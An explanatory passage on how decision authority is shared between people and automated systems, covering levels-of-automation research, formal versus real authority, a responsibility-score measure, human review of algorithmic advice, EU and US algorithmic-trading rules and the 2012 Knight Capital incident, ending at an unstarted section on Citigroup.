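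A low decision level can also mislead when software plays no part in the choice. The clerk could apply the finance manager's oldest-first rule by hand. Decision selection would then be at level 1, the lowest possible, but the clerk would decide almost nothing. The model separates the machine's part in choosing from the rest of the machine's work. The part of the choice that the machine doesn't make may belong to a manager or to whoever wrote the filter, rather than to the operator.

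### Breaking the decision into smaller parts

Mica Endsley and David Kaber divided the work differently in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Their four functions are monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. Each level of their taxonomy assigns every function to the person, the computer or both. These are six of the ten levels:

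| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

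The firm's original software, which sent the payments that the clerk picked, is close to batch processing. The taxonomy also makes it easier to see when a person's options are restricted. In a rigid system, the person can select only from options the computer has generated, while under batch processing they can also add their own. A clerk who can only tick boxes and a clerk who can add a payment both "select", but only the second can do something the software's designer did not anticipate.

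Endsley and Kaber tested these levels on 30 people doing a simulated control task in which the automation sometimes failed. While the automation worked, participants performed best when the computer handled implementation. After a failure, they recovered less well if the computer had been handling it. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

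The results for selection are the most relevant to authority. When the computer chose the option, participants had a lower workload and higher situation awareness, although performance improved only slightly. Situation awareness can therefore rise while decision authority falls, so a designer who measures only awareness might wrongly conclude that the operator is more in control.

### The lumberjack effect and the dispute over it

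Later researchers asked whether automation in general makes routine work easier and failures worse. Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the four-stage model, and others call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. To test it, they had to turn the profile of levels across the four stages back into one quantity, the degree of automation. A system has a higher degree if it has higher levels within a stage or if its automation reaches later stages. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* still uses the concept in this form, and *Transparent systems, opaque results* reduces it to whether an aid only diagnoses a situation or also advises what to do.

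The largest test was a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Linda Onnasch. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The analysis ranked the degrees in each experiment and checked how consistently performance, workload and awareness rose or fell with them, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1. On average, the correlation with a higher degree of automation was:

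- +0.51 for routine performance;
- −0.34 for performance when people had to take over after a breakdown;
- −0.24 for workload;
- −0.29 for situation awareness.

Higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but also lowered awareness and worsened performance after failures, according to the summary by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

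The trade-off was much stronger in the six experiments that compared support for analysis with support for choosing an action, with correlations of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure is fragile because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. The comparison is still the best experimental evidence that the boundary between analysis and decision marks a real difference in how people work. One explanation is that people who choose the action themselves stay familiar with the situation, so they are better prepared to take over.

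The ranking method also can't make some comparisons that matter for authority. It can rank the two versions of the accounts software, because the one that picks invoices is at least as automated at every stage. It can't rank the version in which the clerk picks against the third office, where the clerk gathers the information and the program decides. The first is more automated in the early stages and the second in the later ones, and there is no common unit for weighing these differences. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis made such a comparison, so the problem did not arise there. But someone would need that comparison to distinguish a machine that does most of the work from one that makes the decision.

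Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results would hold outside the laboratory. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and that most of the effects in those four were zero. They then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, and the experiment compared manual work with three degrees of automation in a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after failures did not appear.

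Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. First, the study tested the failure of a valve in the plant, but the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, and working automation might well help people deal with a faulty valve. Second, the measure of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important, and someone may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Third, Jamieson and Skraaning gave little weight to the operators' own ratings, which did show more trouble at higher degrees of automation. Fourth, only eight crews took part, perhaps too few to detect a difference. Fifth, the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures.

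Endsley has since endorsed all of these objections except the one about the valve, which Endsley considers representative of many real failures. Endsley adds that the crews probably expected a fault after the first scenario, and that small samples also weaken some of the earlier studies that found no effect, one of which had six participants. On this view, the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few studies that fail to find it do not refute it. Endsley also counts real accidents as evidence, and attributes 58% of the 26 aircraft accidents and incidents in Gawron's list to people who had lost track of the situation.

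Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). When they added data from two more scenarios, response time and task performance still showed no significant effect. They also rejected the suggestion that the crews had little else to do, since the operators were dealing with several developing problems at once.

The objection about the valve seems strong to the extent that the lumberjack effect is a claim about what happens when a person loses the machine's help, because the crews never lost it. But the objection doesn't show that the general claim holds for expert operators. Few studies have tested it on them, and accident reports can't show how often crews using heavy automation coped with failures that nobody wrote up. The trade-off has good support for fairly simple laboratory tasks, but it remains an open question for experienced crews in complex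 plants, as Wickens and colleagues themselves say.

The difficulty of assigning realistic systems to a level is a less prominent finding, but it may be more damaging to the use of levels for judging real organisations. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) re-examined a 1998 simulator study in which experts had classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. They tried to confirm the classification by counting the automatic devices involved, how long each was active and how often people had to take over from them. Different calculations gave conflicting results that also differed from the experts' classification, and almost any classification was possible. Several airlines also wrote policies around a simple hierarchy of levels, but dropped it because pilots could combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features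 in ways that had no natural order.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others can answer some doubts about its use in design. Better levels would help with prediction, but both sides of this dispute are arguing about performance, workload and situation awareness. These measures relate to whether operators can use their authority, but none of them shows how much authority they have. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that awareness was moderately associated with better task performance. In the terms of Flemisch and colleagues, an operator who has lost track of the plant may have more authority than ability. In the nuclear experiment, the crews followed set procedures in every condition, including the manual one, so whoever wrote those procedures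 had already decided much of what the crews would do, regardless of how many steps the computer carried out.

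## Does a person who approves or can veto still decide?

A person with the right to approve or refuse a machine's proposals has formal authority over them, but may still have little effect on what happens. The same gap exists between people. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes companies where shareholders have limited control over the board, the board may take its lead from the top executives, and the executives often rubber-stamp the projects that divisions send them. Each group could refuse what the group below it proposes, but often doesn't, because the people below know more about the projects and overruling them blindly may lead to something worse.

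### How an uninformed superior loses control

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. They have at least three to choose from, which look identical until someone investigates. Some are bad enough that picking at random would be foolish. The superior has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*.

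A superior who succeeds picks her favourite project, whatever the subordinate suggests. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, since on average it is better for her than doing nothing. If both fail, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eaB* − *g*(*E*)

where

- *B* is the profit from her favourite project;
- *a* is the congruence of their interests, meaning the fraction of *B* that she can expect from his favourite project (it is 1 if they want the same thing);
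- *g*(*E*) is what it costs her, mostly in time and attention, to become informed with probability *E*.

The first term comes from projects she picks and the second from proposals she accepts. If *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.9, she picks the project in 10% of cases, accepts his proposal in 81% (0.9 × 0.9), and they do nothing in the other 9%. She keeps her formal right in every case, because she could have refused any of his proposals. In a version of the model where she starts to investigate only when a proposal arrives, as people who review a machine's suggestions usually do, her share drops to 9% and his stays at 81%.

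It can be sensible for her to know so little. When she becomes informed, she gets *B* instead of what his proposal would have given her, so she gains (1 − *ea*)*B* on average. With *e* at 0.9 and *a* at 0.8, that is 0.28*B*. If he is informed 99% of the time and *a* is 0.95, it is only about 0.06*B*, which may not be worth the time it takes her to become informed. Superiors therefore have the least reason to check their most competent and trustworthy subordinates, who end up with most of the real authority.

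Overload makes this worse. Suppose the superior has ten subordinates instead of one and divides her attention equally among them. If the subordinates work as hard as before, the total attention she is willing to give stays the same, so each gets a tenth of it. If she was informed about half of one subordinate's projects, she is now informed about 5% of each subordinate's projects. With *e* at 0.9, the share of projects that a subordinate settles rises from 45% to about 86%.

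Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole consider a product that will become obsolete on a known date, so each week the superior spends checking the proposal loses a week of sales. The shorter the product's life, the sooner she stops checking and approves the proposal, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves it without looking. They also mention external members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished.

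The superior's right to refuse can be useful even when she is uninformed. It is useless in the model because the model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never harms her. If some projects would lose her money, she can refuse to approve anything until he proves that his isn't one of them. A reviewer who can demand evidence from a machine in this way has more real authority than one who can only say yes or no.

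A veto that comes after the action has started is usually weaker than prior approval, because stopping the action costs something. If recalling a transfer costs the building firm €300 in fees and staff time, the clerk has no reason to recall one over an error of €200. The same clerk would have refused that payment beforehand, when refusing was free. Aghion and Tirole call this arrangement contingent delegation. The superior intervenes only when the loss is larger than the cost of reversing the decision, so how much authority she keeps depends on that cost.

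### What changes when the subordinate is software

The subordinate in the original model has a personal stake, such as career prospects, and investigates less if he expects the superior to overrule him. A firm therefore does best if its superiors have somewhat more subordinates than they can properly supervise, because overloaded superiors interfere less and their subordinates then show more initiative. This argument for overload does not apply to payment software, which examines every invoice no matter how often the clerk rejects its suggestions. Overload is still likely to grow, because a firm has to pay a wage for each extra human subordinate, whereas a program that proposes 600 payments can propose 6,000 at almost no extra cost.

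Software can favour outcomes that the reviewer would not choose, depending on who set its goals. A clerk who wrote the rule to pay the oldest invoices first, and who approves the payment list unread, is mostly carrying out their own earlier decision. But if the software's supplier designed it to favour companies that offer discounts for early payment, the same clerk is carrying out the supplier's decision.

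How hard a person works can also depend on the machine. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a firm with a human agent and an AI. The AI finds the firm's best project with probability *q*, without any effort. In the simplest version, the human becomes informed with probability 1 − *q* if the AI has the final say, and with probability 1 − *qk* if the human has it, where *k* is the fraction of the human's possible benefit that the AI's choice would provide. If *q* is 0.9 and *k* is 0.8, the probabilities are 10% and 28%. In this model, the human tries harder when they have the final say, but a good AI still makes them try less than they would alone.

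This effect can make a mediocre AI worse than no AI. Suppose a human working alone would always find the right project. If an AI that succeeds half the time has the final say, the human's success rate also falls to half, so both fail in a quarter of cases. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI, or even one biased in ways employees dislike, to keep employees alert. The result is theoretical and assumes people work only for what they get out of the project. A professional who takes pride in careful checking, or fears losing a licence, might behave differently.

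### Measuring how much the person contributes

Aghion and Tirole suggest that researchers could measure real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but they point out that subordinates don't propose what they know the superior would reject, so a superior with strong control may never need to overrule anyone. A superior may also deliberately let small matters pass to encourage initiative, while still stepping in on important ones. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, which can't be done by simply counting how often superiors overrule subordinates.

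Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a more general measure, the responsibility score. It uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome, measured in bits. For a yes/no outcome in which "yes" has probability *p*, the entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with a 5% chance has about 0.29 bits, and a certain event has none. If *Z* is what finally happens and *Y* is what the machine puts out, the responsibility score is

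*H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

The score is the uncertainty about the result that remains after seeing the machine's output, divided by the uncertainty beforehand. It is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the result and 1 if the two are unrelated. Douer and Meyer attribute the remaining uncertainty to the person. They use "responsibility" to mean causal contribution averaged over many cases, whereas Flemisch and colleagues use it in the sense of duty or blame.

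For example, suppose a machine recommends "yes" for half of all applications and "no" for the other half, and a reviewer reverses 5% of each. Half of the final answers are still "yes", so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, the only uncertainty left is whether the reviewer reversed it, so the score is about 0.29. If the reviewer reverses only 1% of each, the score is about 0.08. The score falls more slowly than the number of reversals because rare reversals are hard to predict.

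Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while a person makes the final choice about each. They describe how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets by a sensitivity, the distance in standard deviations between the average readings for the two kinds of object. They assume the person knows how good the machine is and combines both sources of information in the best possible way. If the person and the machine value the outcomes the same way, the score falls below 20% once the machine's sensitivity is more than double the person's, and is very close to 0 once it is more than triple. The person could overrule the machine every time but, much like Aghion and Tirole's superior, rarely has a good reason to.

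The score rises when the person's values differ from those of the machine's designers. If the machine has three times the person's sensitivity and the person weighs errors as the designers did, the score is under 10%. It rises to between 40% and 50% if the person's threshold for attacking differs from the machine's by a factor of more than ten, for instance because the person considers the death of a civilian far worse than the designers did. A rational person then relies less on the machine, even though it is better at telling targets from civilians.

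Approval and veto can also get the same score. In Douer and Meyer's example, the person decides about every object, and the two designs differ only in whether the person must act to start the attack or to stop it. The model leaves out time, so it effectively sets *s*, the chance of silence in the share-buying example, to zero. That is realistic only if the person has plenty of time to respond.

### What the responsibility score can miss

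A high score doesn't require good judgement. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin scores 1, because the machine's output doesn't help predict the result. A reviewer who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores 0, because the machine's output predicts the result perfectly.

Agreement lowers the score regardless of the reason for it. One radiologist may study every scan and reach the machine's conclusion in 99% of cases. Another may mean to approve everything but click the wrong button 1% of the time. In a balanced task both score 0.08, although the first would have caught a serious fault in the machine and the second would not. To tell them apart, we would need to know what each would have done if the machine had been wrong. We could test this, for example, by mixing some known errors into the results they review.

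The score also depends on which cases the analyst counts. Suppose the software that shows the clerk only 40 of the 600 unpaid invoices proposes to pay all 40, and the clerk refuses one. If the analyst counts only those 40, the clerk scores 1, because the machine's output is always "pay" and so can't explain any of the variation. If the analyst counts all 600, the clerk scores about 0.03. The second figure is closer to the truth, because the software had already ruled out the other 560. Douer and Meyer's general formula accounts for everything the machine acquired and worked out, but a real firm's records may include only what reached the screen.

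Finally, the measure assumes that people and machines behave consistently over time. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2018 study found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back toward their previous habits. An average over the whole period would describe neither phase. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score at intervals to see whether it stabilises.

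*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes a later test of the measure on 60 students. The students acted as quality inspectors and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed a machine's classification of the item. The researchers varied how much the lengths of good and bad items overlapped, which gave each student either a weak or a strong ability to tell them apart (sensitivities of 1 and 2.3). Every student worked with both a weak and a strong machine. The table compares the score a perfectly rational person would have with the average score the researchers measured.

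| Person | Machine | Rational score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted most of these averages fairly well. It failed for weak inspectors paired with a strong machine, who contributed almost four times as much as they should have. Together, inspector and machine reached a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so the inspectors would have done better to rely only on the light. Their high score shows that they influenced the result, but that influence made it worse. Someone who wants people to keep control and someone who wants fewer defective items could draw opposite conclusions from this experiment.

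### Answering for work that someone else does

A reviewer with a score of 0.08 may still be responsible for every result. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) examines a related problem in aviation, where one agent has the authority to carry out a task while another is responsible for its outcome. The paper credits David Woods with first identifying such mismatches in 1985. Its definition of authority is narrower than decision authority because it covers only who has to execute a task.

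Anyone responsible for another agent's work has to monitor it and may have to intervene. In *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014), Feigh and Pritchett divide a team's work into taskwork, which the team has to do in any case, and teamwork, which arises only because different agents do different parts. Giving a task to a machine removes some of the person's taskwork but may add teamwork.

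Ijtsma and colleagues simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport under one air traffic controller. They combined five ways of dividing the tasks between air and ground with five ways of dividing the responsibility, for 25 arrangements. Whenever one agent performed an action that another was responsible for, the simulation added a monitoring action, which the responsible agent always carried out instantly and without error. Partly because of this rule, the total demands on each agent depended more on what it was responsible for than on what it did. Real controllers might skip the monitoring when they are busy, which would reduce their workload but leave them responsible for things they hadn't checked.

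In the opposite problem, which Douer and Meyer call a responsibility-authority double bind, an operator has a role to fulfil but lacks the authority to take the necessary actions. That operator needs a right to intervene, while a controller who has that right but too much to monitor needs fewer aircraft or more colleagues.

### Do human reviewers correct algorithmic advice?

How often people follow a machine's advice varies widely. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases, and another study in which judges followed a risk assessment's recommendations 70% of the time.

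A person who departs from an algorithm's advice does not necessarily correct an error. The judges who received the risk assessments made about as many errors in predicting who would reoffend as judges who did not. In another experiment that *Man and machine* describes, people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. This resembles the result for Douer and Meyer's weak inspectors.

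Some judges, however, outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. Their screening tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, which the staff narrowed to 9%. The paper also describes an experiment in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. The overall rate of intervention could therefore look healthy even if people intervened in the wrong cases.

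*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the largest of these experiments on hiring and lending, with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task. Some participants had no AI support, while others had advice from either a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, or a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers explained the difference to the participants and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

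The warning made little difference, because participants followed the two kinds of advice equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the generic AI, they favoured men and also turned against Italian applicants. The fair AI removed the gender gap but did not reduce nationality bias. In follow-up interviews, professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override an AI.

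However, even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants were far apart, participants chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. In a balanced task, a person who departs from the machine in 45% of cases has a responsibility score of 0.99. That score implies that the AI had almost no influence, yet the AI changed which group the choices favoured. A small influence in the same direction over thousands of decisions can greatly affect the people being assessed, even if each reviewer decides most cases for their own reasons.

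Other hiring experiments found people more willing to follow a biased system. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington study in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, but participants' choices tended to reflect the bias in the advice.

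Most of this evidence comes from simplified tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on oversight as either largely conceptual or based mostly on controlled studies with artificial verification tasks. A student who judges rectangles and a recruiter who chooses between strangers in an online experiment have little to lose. An employee who overrides a system at work may have to explain the delay to a manager, which could make overrides rarer. The employee may also know the applicant's circumstances and could therefore make better decisions about when to override.

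### When the score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to settle which act counts as the decision when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan on the basis of negative information from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score but withheld the factors and weights behind it as trade secrets. It maintained that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

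Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If only a bank's refusal counted as a decision, the article might not apply when a bank employee had signed the refusal letter.

The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the referring German court's finding that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, nobody disputed that the scoring was automatic or that Article 22 covers the refusal of credit, but it was less clear that a score could be a decision.

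The Court relied partly on the GDPR's right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If the score were only a preparatory step, the agency would not have to provide that information, and the bank generally couldn't because it doesn't have it. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

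In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had the formal authority and the Court looked for the real authority. The Court's test resembles asking how often the bank's own judgement changes the result, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the responsibility score. A bank whose staff studied each file and independently agreed with the score would also refuse almost everyone with a low one. The finding also covers only low scores. If a good score doesn't guarantee a loan, the agency has something closer to a veto, and the bank still decides among the applicants who pass. Whoever set the cutoff score, the agency or the bank, has a large share of the authority, but the ruling doesn't depend on which of them set it.

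### Five questions about authority

These sources suggest five questions to ask about any arrangement in which people and machines share decisions.

1. **Who may take or stop the action?** This is a question about formal authority, and contracts, laws and software permissions usually contain the answer. It should include people outside the working pair, such as a manager who can switch the system off, and what it costs to reverse an action that has already started.
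2. **Have they the information and time?** *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) considers a human in the loop weak evidence of oversight unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system. Useful evidence includes the number of cases per hour and whether reviewers can see what the machine left out.
3. **How often does their judgement change the result?** Rates of refusal and the responsibility score are a start. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for rejections and the time spent on reviews as well, and combining the figures with a close look at individual cases, because a high correction rate does not prove that oversight is good.
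4. **Who set the goal and thresholds?** A reviewer who approves everything may be carrying out their own policy or someone else's. The answer could be a manager, a supplier, a regulator or several of them.
5. **Who can change the arrangement?** This is change authority, and it includes the power to replace the goal, move the threshold, alter the time limit or take the decision back from the machine.

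Suppose the clerk who has ten minutes to review 600 payments refuses about three a month, usually because a supplier has phoned to complain. The clerk has formal authority over each payment but very little real authority. The finance manager who wrote the oldest-first rule has most of the real authority. If the firm gave the clerk two hours, the delivery notes and the right to edit the rule, the clerk would make many more decisions, but the software would stay at level 5 on the ten-level scale.

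## Who decides in automated trading?

A trading program may send hundreds of orders in less than a second, too fast for anyone to review even a few of them first, so people at trading firms seldom approve orders one by one. They exercise most of their authority by choosing a strategy and setting limits beforehand, or by stopping the program in an emergency.

### One order from price to purchase

Suppose a firm trades shares with its own money. Its program follows 300 European stocks and buys those that have fallen further than similar ones, because they often recover within minutes. One morning it buys 2,000 shares in a brewery for €30,000. The table splits this purchase into six steps and places each on the four-stage model and the ten-level scale.

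| Step | What the program does | Stage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market data | Collects prices from four exchanges | Information acquisition | Not covered |
| Signal | Forecasts that the share will rise by 0.2% | Information analysis | Not covered |
| Choice of trade | Decides to buy, because the forecast gain exceeds the cost of trading | Decision selection | 10 |
| Sizing | Settles on 2,000 shares | Decision selection | 10 |
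| Routing | Splits the order and picks an exchange for each part | Decision selection and action implementation | 10 |
| Execution | Submits the parts and cancels any that find no seller | Action implementation | 10 |

The program scores 10 from the choice of trade onwards because it doesn't consult the firm's traders about an order or let them change one.

Routing is hard to place in one stage. Sending an order to an exchange is an action, but splitting it and choosing where each part goes are decisions that affect the price. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017), usually called RTS 6, instead distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms, which generate and submit the resulting orders. A firm can automate either without the other. If a fund manager picks the brewery and an execution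 algorithm buys the shares over an afternoon, the four-stage model classifies this as a manual decision followed by automated action, although the algorithm may make hundreds of choices about timing and price.

### Limits, switches and human reaction time

Three people at the invented firm shaped the purchase without seeing it. The head of trading chose the strategy, and could have told the program to buy rising shares instead. A risk manager limited each order to €50,000 and the program's total holdings to €5 million. An operations manager can shut the program down. The firm is at level 10 for every order it sends, even though people choose the program's strategy, limit its risk and can shut it down.

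In an emergency, the limits work much faster than the person at the switch. Suppose a fault makes the program send 1,000 orders a second, each for €1,000. If the operations manager needs two seconds to react, 2,000 orders get through, worth €2 million. That assumes the manager sees the fault at once. RTS 6 allows up to five seconds for an automatic alert to appear, which would bring the total to seven seconds and 7,000 orders. In general, the number of orders that escape is

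*r*(*a* + *h*)

where *r* is the number of orders per second, *a* is the delay before the alert and *h* is the time the person takes to respond.

The risk manager's €5 million limit stops the same fault after five seconds, about when the alert appears. A limit of €500,000 would stop it after half a second, before anyone could react. But on ordinary days it would restrict the program to about 16 purchases the size of the brewery order. Someone has to weigh the lost trades against the protection, so setting a limit is a business decision as well as a safety measure.

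Having a person approve each order in advance would not work at this speed. If a reviewer needs two seconds per order, the firm needs 2,000 people reviewing at the same time, and every price will be at least two seconds old when they finish.

A switch can't reverse completed trades either. The "kill functionality" in RTS 6 lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. If sellers have already filled the 2,000 faulty orders, the firm owns the shares and has to sell them at whatever price it can get.

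### Where the law draws the line

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines algorithmic trading in Article 4(1)(39). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, gives the same definition in its glossary entry *algorithmic trading*. Trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm, with "limited or no human intervention", automatically determines individual parameters of orders, such as whether to place an order, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to trading venues, process orders without determining any parameter, confirm orders or handle completed trades.

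The exclusion for routing is narrow. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, explained in an answer to firms' questions (2022) that a routing system falls within the definition of algorithmic trading if it also slices orders or automatically redirects the unfilled parts. The invented program's routing step would therefore count even if people did everything before it.

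Some firms argue that they don't trade algorithmically because a trader authorises each order. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, rejects this argument because an algorithm has still determined parameters of the order. Another EU provision similarly treats a system as having limited human intervention if it makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders. Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* reproduces the British version of this provision. ESMA does exclude an algorithm that only informs a trader of an opportunity from its definition of algorithmic trading, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic either.

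This puts the legal boundary roughly between levels 4 and 5 of the ten-level scale, where the program takes over placing the order. The boundary can separate people who have the same real authority. Two traders may both accept every suggestion, one typing the orders in by hand and the other clicking to accept. Only the second is clearly trading algorithmically, though neither decides much. For credit scores, the Court of Justice instead asked how strongly lenders relied on them. ESMA's approach is easier to apply because a supervisor can check which parameters the software set without studying the trader's habits.

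The legal definition also covers a trader who chooses every share and uses software only to split up the orders. So the definition doesn't show who chose the trade, and it probably doesn't need to, because a flood of faulty orders can disrupt a market regardless of who chose them. For the same reason, the testing requirements in RTS 6 don't apply to an algorithm that only picks investments and leaves people to carry out the trades by hand. If the rules were mainly about who is in charge, that algorithm would be a particular concern.

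Once a firm trades algorithmically, however, RTS 6 requires it to assign several powers to particular people:

- Someone designated by senior management must authorise each new execution algorithm or substantial update.
- Before deployment, the firm must set limits on prices, the value and number of orders, positions, and the number of instruments and trading venues.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee restarts it.
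- If the controls block an order that the firm still wants to send, the risk management function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. This is only for exceptional cases.
- The firm must record who made and who approved each material change to the software.

Most of these duties concern change authority. Firms must also test that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and that they can switch it off in stressed markets when necessary.

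The main American rule is *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), known as the market access rule. It applies to brokers and dealers with access to an exchange or similar trading system, however they generate their orders, so it doesn't have to define an algorithm. Their controls must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, and orders that look erroneous or duplicated. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it can't let its customers set the financial limits on their own orders. As an exception, it may assign some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

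### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how a fault in the firm's order router cost it more than $460 million. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The router, called SMARS, received customers' orders and split them into smaller ones where necessary. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

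In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. On 1 August the reused setting activated Power Peg on that server. Because Power Peg no longer had its counter, it kept sending orders for purchases and sales that Knight had already completed.

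SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. That is nearly 1,500 trades a second, so the invented rate of 1,000 orders a second is not extreme. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in the other 74. It later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called the first enforcement action under the market access rule.

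People had several opportunities to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any control that could stop orders. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and did not display limits, so anyone watching had to know them already.

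Knight also had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians searched for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

SMARS was near the top of the ten-level scale for splitting and sending orders, because nobody approved the smaller orders or could veto them individually. Knight's staff could still have disconnected SMARS at any time, which the score alone doesn't show. They had the authority to do so, but they didn't know what was wrong and had no rule for acting before they found out. A better switch would have helped only if someone had used it sooner, and cancelling unexecuted orders would not have stopped SMARS from sending new ones.

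The easiest remedies were available before trading began. The SEC concludes that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. An automatic limit could have contained it even after the technician's mistake. ESMA now expects firms to compare the combined size of the smaller orders with the original order, to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop.

### Citigroup's London desk, 2022

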